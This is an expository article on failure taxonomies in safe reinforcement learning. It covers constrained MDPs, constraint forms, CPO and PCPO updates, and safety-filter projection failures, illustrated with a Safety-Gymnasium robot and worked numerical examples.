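# Failure taxonomies in safe reinforcement learning and their use in comparing methods

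## Constrained reinforcement learning and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The state then changes and the agent acts again. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The policy may be random, giving each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy, now usually a neural network, to increase the expected total reward per episode.

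In safe reinforcement learning, the environment gives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost records harm or rule-breaking, and the designer limits how much of it a policy may accumulate. The designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and train as usual, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty produces which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a limit, the designer sets the desired level directly. However, someone still has to write the cost function, and an agent can stay well within its limit while doing harm that the function leaves out.

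The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. For an episode of T steps, with reward r_t and cost c_t at step t, define

J_R(π) = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T]

J_C(π) = E[c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T]

where E is the average over all the episodes that π could produce, given the randomness in the starting state, in the environment and in the policy's own choices. The problem is then to

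maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the whole exercise presupposes that at least one feasible policy exists. A task with several kinds of harm can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Many papers discount the sums by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that later steps count for less. This greatly changes what d means. With γ = 0.99, a robot that behaves safely for the first half of a 1,000-step episode and unsafely on every one of the remaining 500 steps has a discounted cost of only about 0.65. Ray and colleagues use the undiscounted sum in their evaluations, which gives the same episode a cost of 500.

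### The running example: a robot among hazards

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of simulated tasks of the same name for testing safe reinforcement learning, along with a library of 16 algorithms. The collection grew out of Safety Gym, a suite of robot navigation tasks that Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2019 as a common benchmark for researchers. One of the collection's simpler tasks is called PointGoal1.

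The robot, Point, moves on a flat plane and has two controls, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. It has to reach a goal, a circle on the floor, and earns reward both for getting closer and for arriving. When it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else and the rest of the layout stays the same, so a good policy reaches many goals in one episode. Hazards, which are also circles on the floor, are scattered about. They aren't solid, so the robot can drive straight through them. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of each episode, which prevents the robot from memorising a safe route.

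In the Safety Gym version, the cost is 1 on each step the robot spends inside a hazard and 0 on every other step. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the usual limit is d = 25, so the robot may spend an average of 2.5% of its time in hazards.

Several design choices in this set-up determine what counts as a violation before training begins. A step spent just inside the edge of a hazard incurs the same cost as a step at its centre. The Safety Gym layout also contains a vase, which represents a fragile object, but hitting it incurs no cost at this level of difficulty. The limit of 25 is also a choice, since Ray and colleagues deliberately left the limit out of the environment for the system's human designer to set. When Ji and colleagues trained a policy on PointGoal1 with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that ignores cost), its average cost per episode was 48.20, which is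 nearly double the limit of 25 but would satisfy a limit of 50.

### Four forms of constraint

The CMDP inequality limits an average, but a designer might want to limit other things. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collect seven common formulations and work out how they are related. Four of them matter most for deciding whether a policy has failed.

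The most popular constraint limits expected cumulative cost, J_C(π) ≤ d. It suits harms that add up and that good episodes can offset, such as machine wear or use of a shared resource.

A chance constraint bounds the probability that something bad happens at any point in the episode: P(the agent enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ, for some small δ. It suits harms that cannot be undone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft landing, where the designer accepts a small risk of a crash and the average number of crashes per landing is not a very helpful measure. The bad event can also be an episode going over budget, so anyone who reports a probability of violation needs to say which event they mean.

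A state-wise constraint has to hold at every step, with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues mention altitude corridors for drones and torque limits on a robot arm, which can suffer permanent damage the first time the torque goes too high.

Finally, a designer can keep the cumulative budget but require every episode to stay within it: P(c_1 + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1. This matters in drug dosing, for example, because a patient who receives too large a total dose over a course of treatment is not helped by other patients receiving less.

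A robot that touches hazards on exactly 20 steps of every PointGoal1 episode can be fully compliant or fail in every episode, depending on the constraint. Its expected cost is 20, below the limit of 25, and it also meets that budget in each episode because every episode has the same cost. Under a state-wise rule against entering hazards, however, it commits 20 violations per episode. It also fails any chance constraint on entering a hazard, since it enters one with certainty.

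One might hope that the four forms at least line up from lenient to strict, so that a policy which fails one fails everything stricter. They do not. Compare the steady robot with an erratic one that avoids hazards completely in four episodes out of five and spends 100 steps in them in the fifth:

| Constraint | Steady robot: 20 hazard steps in every episode | Erratic robot: 100 hazard steps in one episode of five |
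|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | Met (20) | Met (20) |
| Cost at most 25 in every episode | Met | Broken in 20% of episodes |
| Chance of entering any hazard at most 0.25 | Broken (chance is 1) | Met (chance is 0.2) |
| No hazard contact at any step | Broken 20 times per episode | Broken 100 times in one episode of five |

The second and third rows rank the two robots in opposite orders, and both robots are plausible. In the results of Ji and colleagues for PointGoal1, a method called PCPO (projection-based constrained policy optimization) averaged a cost of 20.48. That meets the benchmark's standard, but it also means the robot regularly entered hazards, which violates the state-wise standard. The erratic robot is plausible because, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, the best policy in a CMDP sometimes has to be random. A mixture of riskier and safer actions can land exactly on the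 limit when no fixed choice does. Such a policy can satisfy an expected-cost limit and still exceed a per-episode budget.

There are some exact relations between the forms. The probability of entering a hazard at least once cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in hazards. This follows from Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability that any of several events happens by the sum of their probabilities. A designer can therefore guarantee at most a 5% chance of contact by imposing an expected-cost limit of 0.05. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation because every policy that satisfies the substitute constraint also satisfies the original, though the substitute may rule out some acceptable policies. The relation is no use at d = 25, since a probability is never greater than 1.

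A per-episode budget is equivalent to a rule that the cost of each step must not exceed the remaining budget. After its 20 hazard steps, the steady robot has 5 left, and it would have to avoid hazards altogether once it had used those. To follow this rule, the agent needs to know how much of the budget it has used, but Point's standard sensor readings (acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic heading) don't include this information. Some algorithms for per-episode budgets solve this problem by adding the remaining budget to the state.

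Wachi and colleagues observe that the strictest constraints, which must hold with probability 1, usually improve safety but reduce task performance, and they let the choice of form depend on the application. Some forms fall between a limit on average cost and a guarantee, such as a limit on the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Classifying a violation therefore requires knowing the constraint's cost function, limit and form.

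### Violations during learning and violations afterwards

A definition of a violation also needs to specify whether it covers training or only the final policy. An agent that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions, so a policy that ends up behaving perfectly may have caused many accidents during training. Those accidents don't matter in a simulator, but on a physical robot they matter as much as any that happen later.

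Ray and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. For the finished policy, they report the average cost per episode, which can be compared with d. For the training run, they report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, a run whose episodes met the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025 or less. They trained the Point robot for 10 million steps, so a run at exactly 0.025 would still include 250,000 steps inside hazards.

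The two measures can disagree about which method is safer. Ray and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with TRPO-Lagrangian, which is based on trust region policy optimization, an older relative of PPO, across all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. They scaled the results so that plain PPO scores 1 on both measures. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the limit by slightly less (0.018 against 0.026), but its training runs had a slightly higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). With three random seeds per task, these gaps are too small to rank the two algorithms, but they show that a reader who sees only one measure could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

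Its proposers acknowledge that cost rate also has limitations. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe episodes can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low cost rate despite very high costs at the start.

How safe an agent can be during learning depends on the method. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment or a store of past experience have to encounter unsafe events repeatedly to learn about them. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues divide methods into two classes. The first aims for safety once learning has converged and only encourages it before then; these methods mostly use cumulative costs. The second tries to guarantee safety from the first step and typically uses state-wise constraints.

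### Four families of method

Most current methods belong to one of four families, depending on whether they apply the constraint to the training objective, each policy update, each action, or the choice of data.

Multiplier methods turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by training on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm updates λ by λ ← λ + α(J_C(π) − d), where α is a small step size, and keeps λ from falling below zero. The penalty on cost therefore rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with this adjustment added.

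Constrained policy updates apply the cost limit at every step of learning. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, searches only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. PCPO first updates the policy to improve reward, then projects the result back onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Both methods rely on approximate predictions, which Ji and colleagues warn occasionally produce bad updates.

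Safety filters correct a policy's proposed actions without changing the policy. Before the robot executes an action, the filter checks whether it would violate a constraint and, if so, replaces it, often with the nearest action that passes the check. Designers use filters mainly for state-wise constraints and build them with techniques such as learned safety layers, control barrier functions (mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe region) and shields derived from logical rules.

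Offline methods learn from a fixed record of behaviour, collected by another policy or by people, and never act in the environment during training. Training therefore causes no new harm, which is their main appeal where exploration is dangerous. However, deployment is the first real test of the policy's estimated cost.

In Wachi and colleagues' classification, CPO, the multiplier methods and most offline methods are designed to limit expected cumulative cost, while the best-known filters are designed to enforce the state-wise rule. Counting individual hazard contacts against a multiplier method therefore judges it by a standard it was not designed to meet. That may still be the right standard for the robot's owner. If so, the problem is the choice of method or constraint, and better training towards an average of 25 will not fix it.

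## Ways of classifying failures

Researchers classify failures in safe reinforcement learning by the constraint the policy broke, the pattern of cost during training, the part of the method that went wrong, or the circumstances of the failure. The field does not appear to have an agreed taxonomy. Libraries, papers and textbooks use their own schemes, and some schemes mix several of these criteria in a single list, which makes failures hard to count.

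### The constraint broken

The simplest way to classify a failure is by the constraint it broke, and the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues collect can supply the labels. Besides the forms described above, these include limits that change from one step to the next. For example, speed limits vary along a route, so 45 km/h can be legal on one stretch of road and a violation on the next. The list doesn't cover every method that aims at safety. Wachi and colleagues note that García and Fernández's 2015 survey had four groups of safety criteria, only one of which was constraints. A method from the worst-case group, for instance, tries to do as well as possible under the worst conditions and may have no cost limit to break.

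When a task has several constraints, the total number of violations may not show which constraints failed. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore proposes counting violations of each constraint separately, alongside the total. In an example from Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three drones provide a communications network and incur a cost when urgent traffic takes longer than 6 milliseconds, a battery drops below 15%, two drones come too close together, or radio interference is too high. If one policy breaks the latency limit on 40 steps, and another breaks it on 38 steps and brings two drones too close together on 2, both have a total of 40 even though only the second risked a collision.

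Separate counts show what happened but not why, and a designer needs to know both to fix the policy.

### The pattern in the training curve

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a case study that sorts algorithms by how their costs behave during training. The study pools the rewards and costs of every episode from 10-million-step training runs on four tasks with five random seeds.

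The case study first contrasts "radical" algorithms, which earn more reward and break the limit more, with "conservative" ones, which do the opposite. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are among the radical algorithms. P3O, a relative of PPO that penalises cost above the limit, earns slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian but exceeds the limit in a smaller share of episodes. PCPO differs from CPO in much the same way.

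The second contrast is between oscillation and stability, which the case study measures by the largest violation and by how often the cost stays below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian does badly on both, and OmniSafe blames the difficulty of choosing a good starting value and learning rate for the multiplier. Three alternatives do better:

- CPPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
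- CUP updates the policy in two stages, the second of which is a projection.
- PPOSaute adds information about the constraint to what the agent observes.

These labels are useful for choosing an algorithm, but they have limits as a classification of failures. "Radical" and "conservative" are relative. P3O is conservative compared with PPO-Lagrangian, but it still has some episodes over the limit. Because the data are pooled over the whole training run, a method that starts badly but finishes safely can look worse than one that is mediocre throughout. The plots also omit data points beyond three standard deviations, so the largest violations may be missing, even though the comparison is partly about extremes.

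A training curve also doesn't identify the cause of a violation, because different causes can produce the same failure signature (the observable pattern of a violation in the logs). For example, cost may swing above and below the limit because a multiplier reacts too late, but noisy cost estimates could produce similar swings. Distinguishing these causes requires another test, such as changing one component and retraining.

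### The part of the method that failed

Engineers who have to repair a system usually want to know which component to look at. Bista gives a table for this purpose that pairs eight symptoms with a likely cause and something to inspect. Five of the eight, in simplified wording, are:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward improves but violations persist | Cost penalty too weak, or multiplier slow to react | The multiplier, the cost estimates and the limit |
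| Policy is too cautious to be useful | Multiplier too large, or cost critic overestimates risk | Accuracy of the cost critic; how often the filter intervenes |
| Barrier-function filter finds no permitted action | Barrier too strict, or range of actions too small | Whether the filter's problem has a solution; errors in its model |
| Critic learns wrong values for actions | Training on proposed actions instead of executed ones | Which actions the training data contain |
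| Safe in simulation, unsafe in deployment | Disturbances or model uncertainty left out | Variety in the simulations; deployment logs |

The fourth row describes an easy mistake to make when training a critic, a network that estimates future reward or cost. Suppose the policy proposes driving at full speed towards a hazard, but the filter makes the robot brake, so nothing bad happens. If the training data record the proposed action rather than the braking, the critic learns that driving at full speed towards a hazard is safe.

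Bista gives no data on how often each cause produces its symptom, and parts of the book read as machine-drafted, so the table is best treated as one practitioner's checklist. Its symptom column also mixes different bases of classification. "Violations persist" describes a result, a filter with no permitted action is a fault inside the method that may or may not lead to a violation, and "Safe in simulation, unsafe in deployment" is mostly about where the failure happened.

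A later chapter of the same book, on common failure modes, has another table for safe reinforcement learning, with five entries. One is "projection mismatch", whose symptom is that the critic learns from unsafe proposals. In the first table, learning from proposals is the cause and the critic's wrong values are the symptom, so an engineer who logged failures with both tables would record the same fact as a cause in one and a symptom in the other.

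The chapter's general approach is more helpful. It separates faults in the problem definition from faults in the algorithm, implementation and evaluation. Under this approach, one symptom can come from any of several layers. For each failure, the engineer asks what the symptom is, what mechanism could have caused it, how to test that explanation and what to fix first. For example, an engineer who finds a persistent violation would check that the cost function is correct before replacing the algorithm.

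### The circumstances

Researchers can also classify failures by the conditions in which they occur. *SAFTER* (2026) presents a safety filter for robot navigation and tests it under low, medium and high shift, meaning departure from the training conditions. The success rate is 98.8% under low shift, 88.6% under medium shift and 61.4% under high shift. The average of the three is about 83%, roughly 22 percentage points above the result under high shift.

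The breakdown also matters for choosing between designs. One version of the system trains without a reward term that discourages the policy from relying on the filter. Its success rates are 95.6%, 94.4% and 76.2%, slightly worse under low shift and much better under high shift. A designer who tested only under low shift would pick the version that is weaker elsewhere. However, success rates do not distinguish accidents, in which the robot hits something, from runs in which it never reaches its goal.

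Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, find that researchers define "shift" inconsistently. The paper separates what changed (for example, the sensors or the way the robot moves), when it changed, and what effects then appeared in the data and in performance. On this view, a fall in the success rate is an effect that a shift may have caused, so an engineer who sees only the fall has not yet identified what changed.

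### Outcome, mechanism and circumstance

The same separation applies to three labels that sound like rival diagnoses:

- A threshold miss is a trained policy whose average cost settles above the limit the method was aiming at. This is an outcome, and it leaves open how the cost got there.
- A projection failure is a violation that occurs because a projection has no feasible answer, or because its answer is unsafe in the real system. This is a mechanism.
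- Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that a policy or cost estimate learned from and those it meets in use. This is a circumstance, and it may do no harm at all.

One run can receive all three labels. Bista notes that a filter may still select an unsafe action if its dynamics model, which describes how the system moves, is wrong. This could happen with a wheeled version of the Point robot.

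Engineers train a policy with PPO-Lagrangian to meet a constraint limit of 25, and put a filter between the policy and the motors to keep the robot out of hazards. A robot travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The filter passes an action only if the robot would still have enough room to stop afterwards, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that leaves enough.

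The filter uses a value of 2 m/s² for a, which was correct when the tyres were new. The tyres have since worn, and the true value is 1 m/s². The policy proposes an action that would leave the robot 0.3 m from a hazard and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 0.25 m and allows the action. But the robot needs 0.5 m, so even if it brakes immediately, it stops 0.2 m inside the hazard. If this happens six times per episode and the robot spends five steps in the hazard each time, the cost is 30 per episode, which is 5 over the limit.

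Engineers could correctly classify this failure in three ways, depending on what they examine, and would probably suggest a different repair for each. An engineer who reads the cost report will find a threshold miss and may suggest retraining the policy to a lower limit. An engineer who replays the filter's calculations will find a projection failure, because the filter approved an unsafe action, and may suggest correcting the value of a in the filter. An engineer who inspects the tyres will find distribution shift and may suggest fitting new ones.

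The labels can also occur separately. PPO-Lagrangian with no filter can exceed its cost limit in an unchanged environment because the multiplier adjusts too slowly. A filter with a perfectly accurate model can fail if it takes over when the robot is moving too fast for any action to stop it in time. If the resulting contacts are brief and rare, the average cost may stay well under the limit of 25, which makes this a projection failure without a threshold miss. If the engineers fit tyres that grip better than the originals, conditions have shifted, but the only effect is that the robot stops earlier than the filter expects.

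A single list of failure types therefore gives unreliable counts. Suppose 100 runs fail in the way just described. A researcher who has to put each run in one category could report 100 threshold misses, 100 projection failures or 100 cases of distribution shift from the same logs. Two papers that chose different categories would seem to disagree about a method's main weakness.

### Recording the labels separately

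The obvious remedy is to record each failure's outcome, mechanism and circumstance separately. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for agents built on language models. The benchmark contains 1,000 records of agents using software tools, of which 497 are unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label for the source of the risk (8 categories), one for what the agent did wrong, called the failure mode (14 categories), and one for the resulting harm (10 categories). Li and colleagues argue that flat taxonomies often mix concepts from different levels, so that labels overlap and the diagnosis is unclear.

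Labelling is still difficult with separate axes. When Li and colleagues had people check the whole dataset, the reviewers changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 records but made 165 corrections to the detailed labels. In a separate study, human agreement on the failure mode was 67.3%, which they attribute partly to categories with very similar meanings. Annotators must also choose between sources when a failure has two, because each axis allows only one label, so the record for a robot with worn tyres and a faulty sensor would omit one of them.

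Reliability engineering has comparable distinctions. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines a *failure cause* (2024) as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure" and a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs", such as a valve that does not open. It defines a *failure mechanism* (2015) as the "process that leads to failure", though that entry is now marked as obsolete. These terms correspond only roughly to circumstance, outcome and mechanism. In particular, the engineering sense of "cause" covers mistakes made during specification and design, whereas a circumstance here is a feature of the conditions in which the method operates.

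Threshold miss, projection failure and distribution shift, as defined above, are working definitions. Another author could reasonably define the categories differently or divide them further. For example, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) distinguishes policies that exceed the budget both on average and in their worst episodes from those that exceed it only in their worst episodes.

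Some entries will also have to be marked "unknown". Wibowo and colleagues know the source of the shift in their experiments because they introduced it themselves, and they leave identifying an unknown source from observed data to future research. The engineers with the wheeled robot do not know the source. Their logs show a cost of 30 and a robot that keeps travelling further than the filter predicted, but worn tyres, a wet floor or a heavier load could each have that effect. The entry for circumstance should therefore read "unknown" until somebody checks.

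## When projection fails to give a safe result

Safe reinforcement learning applies projection to whole policies during training, as in PCPO, and to single actions, as in many safety filters. In both cases, there may be no solution that satisfies the constraints, or the solution may turn out to be unsafe once the robot acts on it. After a failed policy update, the next batch of episodes exceeds the safety limit on average, whereas a failed action projection can end in a collision on the next step.

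### The CPO update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained problems that guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints at each iteration. CPO shares a weakness with many projection methods because it needs a point in a set that may be empty, though it does not literally look for the nearest safe policy.

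The algorithm has only run the current policy, π_k, so it has to predict how nearby policies would do. It does this with advantages. The reward advantage of an action is the extra future reward the agent can expect from taking that action instead of making π_k's usual choice, and the cost advantage is the equivalent for cost. CPO's problem is then to

maximise the mean reward advantage of π

subject to J_C(π_k) + (mean cost advantage of π) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

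and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

where J_C is the discounted cost and both means are over the states that π_k visits. D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within δ of π_k form the trust region, where the predictions should still be reasonably accurate.

This is too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies it again. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of predicted reward, b the gradient of predicted cost, and H the matrix that describes how quickly the divergence grows around π_k. Let c = J_C(π_k) − d be the current excess over the limit. The simplified problem is to

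maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The trust region is now an ellipsoid centred on the current policy, and the cost constraint is a flat boundary with the permitted updates on one side. If the current policy is within the cost limit, leaving it unchanged is always permitted. If it is over the limit, the whole ellipsoid may lie on the wrong side of the boundary.

To find out whether it does, one can ignore reward and look for the largest predicted cut in cost inside the trust region. *ACPO* (2023), which adapts this kind of algorithm to long-run average costs, derives the step for its own recovery routine. With s = bᵀH⁻¹b, the step is

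x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

and it lowers the predicted cost by √(2δs). No update is feasible when c is greater than this. The quantity s expresses how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy, so a larger s makes an excess easier to repair.

For example, if δ = 0.01 and s = 4, the largest possible reduction is √0.08, or about 0.283. One update can therefore bring a policy back within its limit if it exceeds the limit by 0.2, but not if it exceeds it by 0.5.

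In the second case, CPO takes a recovery step. It drops the reward objective for one update and makes the largest predicted cut in cost, which is the x above. This leaves a predicted excess of about 0.217, which the next update can remove if s has not changed much. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm for the same problem, also describes CPO as having these two branches, one for feasible problems and one for infeasible ones.

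A policy may need many recovery steps if it starts far outside the limit. The PPO policy that averaged a cost of 48.20 on PointGoal1 would have a discounted cost of about 4.8 if its hazard steps were spread evenly over the episode and γ were 0.99. The limit of 25 becomes 2.5 on the same scale, so the policy exceeds it by about 2.3. With δ and s as before, CPO would need eight recovery steps to reach a feasible problem.

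Some later algorithms recover differently. ACPO adds some of the reward gradient back into the recovery step. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tries to reduce cost without reducing reward, and stays in recovery until the cost falls to a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the policy from breaking the limit again as soon as normal updates resume.

An infeasible update can explain why a policy stays over its limit, but not how it first exceeded it, because the problem becomes infeasible only when the policy is already over the limit (c > 0). The initial random policy may have started over the limit, or an earlier update that appeared feasible may have pushed the policy over it.

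### Feasible updates that break the limit

Achiam and colleagues also derive a safer version of the update, which adds a penalty for moving away from π_k to the predicted cost. If the first policy is within the limit, this version always has a solution and every later policy satisfies the constraint. However, the penalty is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the steps may be very small. CPO replaces it with the trust region, which permits larger steps and gives a weaker guarantee:

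J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the term added to d is about 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C is only 0.1, the guarantee allows the expected discounted cost to exceed d by up to 140. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee rules out nothing in this case. Actual updates usually do far better than this worst-case bound, but the bound cannot certify that a policy meets a limit of 2.5.

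The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the original problem exactly, using the true advantages. In practice, several kinds of error can cause an update that appears feasible to exceed the limit.

The predictions use states that the old policy visited. If the new policy takes corners more tightly, the Point robot will approach hazards from positions that are rare in the old data. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) states that the predicted reward matches the true reward in value and gradient at the current policy. This match is little evidence that the predictions are accurate for policies further away.

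Linearisation adds to this error. Suppose a policy's cost is 0.05 under its limit and CPO chooses an update that would raise the cost by exactly 0.05 if the cost were linear. If the true cost curves upwards and rises by another 0.03, the new policy is 0.03 over the limit.

Sampling error affects even the estimate of the current cost. For example, a robot might spend 100 steps in hazards in 30% of episodes and none in the rest. Its expected cost is 30, over the limit of 25. If the algorithm collects 20 episodes, the sample will contain five or fewer bad ones about 42% of the time, and the estimated cost will then be 25 or less. The algorithm will then treat the policy as within its limit and update it to increase reward.

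CPO's line search shortens an update until the predicted cost is acceptable, which can catch some of the error from linearisation. But the line search uses the same 20 episodes, so it cannot detect that their costs were lower than average by chance. Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization also attributes updates that break the constraint to inaccurate cost estimates, and cites the Safety Gym experiments of Ray and colleagues, in which CPO failed to meet its cost limit.

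### How PCPO differs

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed PCPO partly to recover better from policies that are already over the limit. PCPO's reward step stays inside the trust region and ignores cost. The projection then finds the closest policy that satisfies the linearised cost constraint, measuring distance either by KL divergence or by the ordinary distance between parameters. In the notation above, with KL divergence, the full update is

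x = ηH⁻¹g − max(0, (η bᵀH⁻¹g + c) / s) H⁻¹b, where η = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g)

The first term is the reward step. The second is the correction for cost, which is zero if the reward step already satisfies the constraint.

PCPO's projection step has no trust region. As long as the cost gradient is nonzero, some policy update satisfies the linearized constraint, however far the current policy exceeds the cost limit. PCPO therefore avoids the problem of an empty feasible set, which can occur in CPO, but the projected policy may be far from the current one, where the linear approximation is less reliable.

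In the example with s = 4 and δ = 0.01, if the reward step has no effect on predicted cost, correcting an excess of 0.2 adds c²/(2s) = 0.005 to the divergence, half the size of the trust region. Correcting an excess of 0.5 adds about 0.031, three times the size of the trust region. For an excess of 0.5, this single PCPO update is predicted to remove the whole excess, whereas a CPO update would leave an excess of 0.217 for later updates to reduce.

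Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit after a PCPO update. If the policy starts within its limit, the bound is the same as CPO's. If it starts over the limit, δ in the formula becomes δ + c²/(2s), which roughly doubles the allowed violation at an excess of 0.5. The proof covers only the version of PCPO that measures distance by KL divergence.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four control tasks, two with simulated robots and two with traffic management. They report that, on average, it had over 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. This suggests that its long corrections are often accurate enough to be useful. But an average over four tasks does not show how often a correction overshoots, or whether the overshoots happen when the excess is large, as the bound implies.

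Someone reading training logs needs to check CPO and PCPO runs differently. A CPO run that stays over its cost limit may have a long series of recovery steps. A PCPO run will have no infeasible updates to count, so the reader has to compare the predicted cost after each projection with the measured cost in the next batch of episodes.

### The nearest safe action

A safety filter solves a smaller problem, many times per second. Given the state z and the policy's proposed action u, it chooses the action v that will

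minimise ½‖v − u‖² subject to h(z, v) ≤ 0

where h expresses the safety constraint. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it has no holes or inward dents, which ensures that there is only one nearest safe action.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s towards an obstacle 12 m ahead and has no room to steer round it. To stop in time, it needs to brake at 12²/(2 × 12) = 6 m/s², but its brakes can deliver at most 4 m/s². No action satisfies the constraint, so the filter cannot find a nearest safe action. Even under full braking, the vehicle will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

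The decisive mistake came half a second earlier, when the vehicle was 18 m away. It needs 18 m to stop at 4 m/s², so full braking would just have worked, but a filter that only checked whether the vehicle's next position was clear would have allowed full speed. Markgraf and colleagues therefore count an action as safe only if it leaves some way to keep the vehicle safe from then on.

With that definition, infeasibility should never happen. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) argue by induction in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a system can stay safe for the whole episode if it starts in a state with a certified safe action and every certified action leads to another such state. If such a filter finds no certified action, one of these premises must have failed. For example, a pedestrian may have stepped into the road closer than the model allowed for, or the operator may have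 switched the filter on when the vehicle was already 12 m away.

The filter's model also determines which kind of projection failure appears in the logs. If the filter uses the true braking deceleration of 4 m/s², it reports that no safe action exists at 12 m. If it uses 6 m/s², it overestimates the braking, as the filter on the robot with worn tyres did, so it records a successful projection even though the vehicle crashes.

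### Zero violations and what they assumed

Krasowski and colleagues tested this kind of guarantee in an early comparison of provably safe methods, which they define as those that guarantee safety during both training and deployment. They compared three ways of intervening: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it to the nearest safe one, and masking, which lets the agent choose only among safe actions. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moved in two dimensions. They used five reinforcement learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each.

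All three approaches had zero safety violations. The unprotected algorithms committed violations throughout training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened less often than the other two.

The zeros depended on several assumptions:

- The system started in a state from which the model could certify a safe action.
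- The model was conformant, meaning that it covered everything safety-relevant that the real system could do.
- Disturbances such as gusts stayed within known bounds.
- The agent observed the state correctly, to within known limits on noise.

In the quadrotor simulation, Krasowski and colleagues drew the disturbances from a bounded set and calculated the safe states for bounded disturbances. The result is good evidence that the theory and the code worked, which is useful because software often fails to meet guarantees that were proved for it. It is not evidence about a machine whose disturbances have no established bound. Krasowski and colleagues say that the experiments confirm safety when the premises of the induction hold.

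In practice, small numerical errors sometimes made the projection's optimisation problem infeasible, and Krasowski and colleagues had to fall back on an earlier solution or a separate failsafe controller. The zero for projection is therefore a result for projection with a backup. They also noticed that because projection puts the action right on the edge of the safe set, a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave very few safe actions to choose from. They suggested that future filters should aim for a point slightly inside the edge.

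Based on their experience with two small tasks in 2022, they did not recommend projection unless the designer already had a suitable controller to build it from. They called for tests on harder tasks.

### When no action can be certified

A filter that relies on a model learned from data cannot guarantee zero violations, but it may be able to bound how often they occur. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) proves such a bound for a filter that does not use projection. The filter samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and keeps the actions whose predicted states are far enough from obstacles to allow for prediction error. If no action qualifies, it executes the one with the best safety score.

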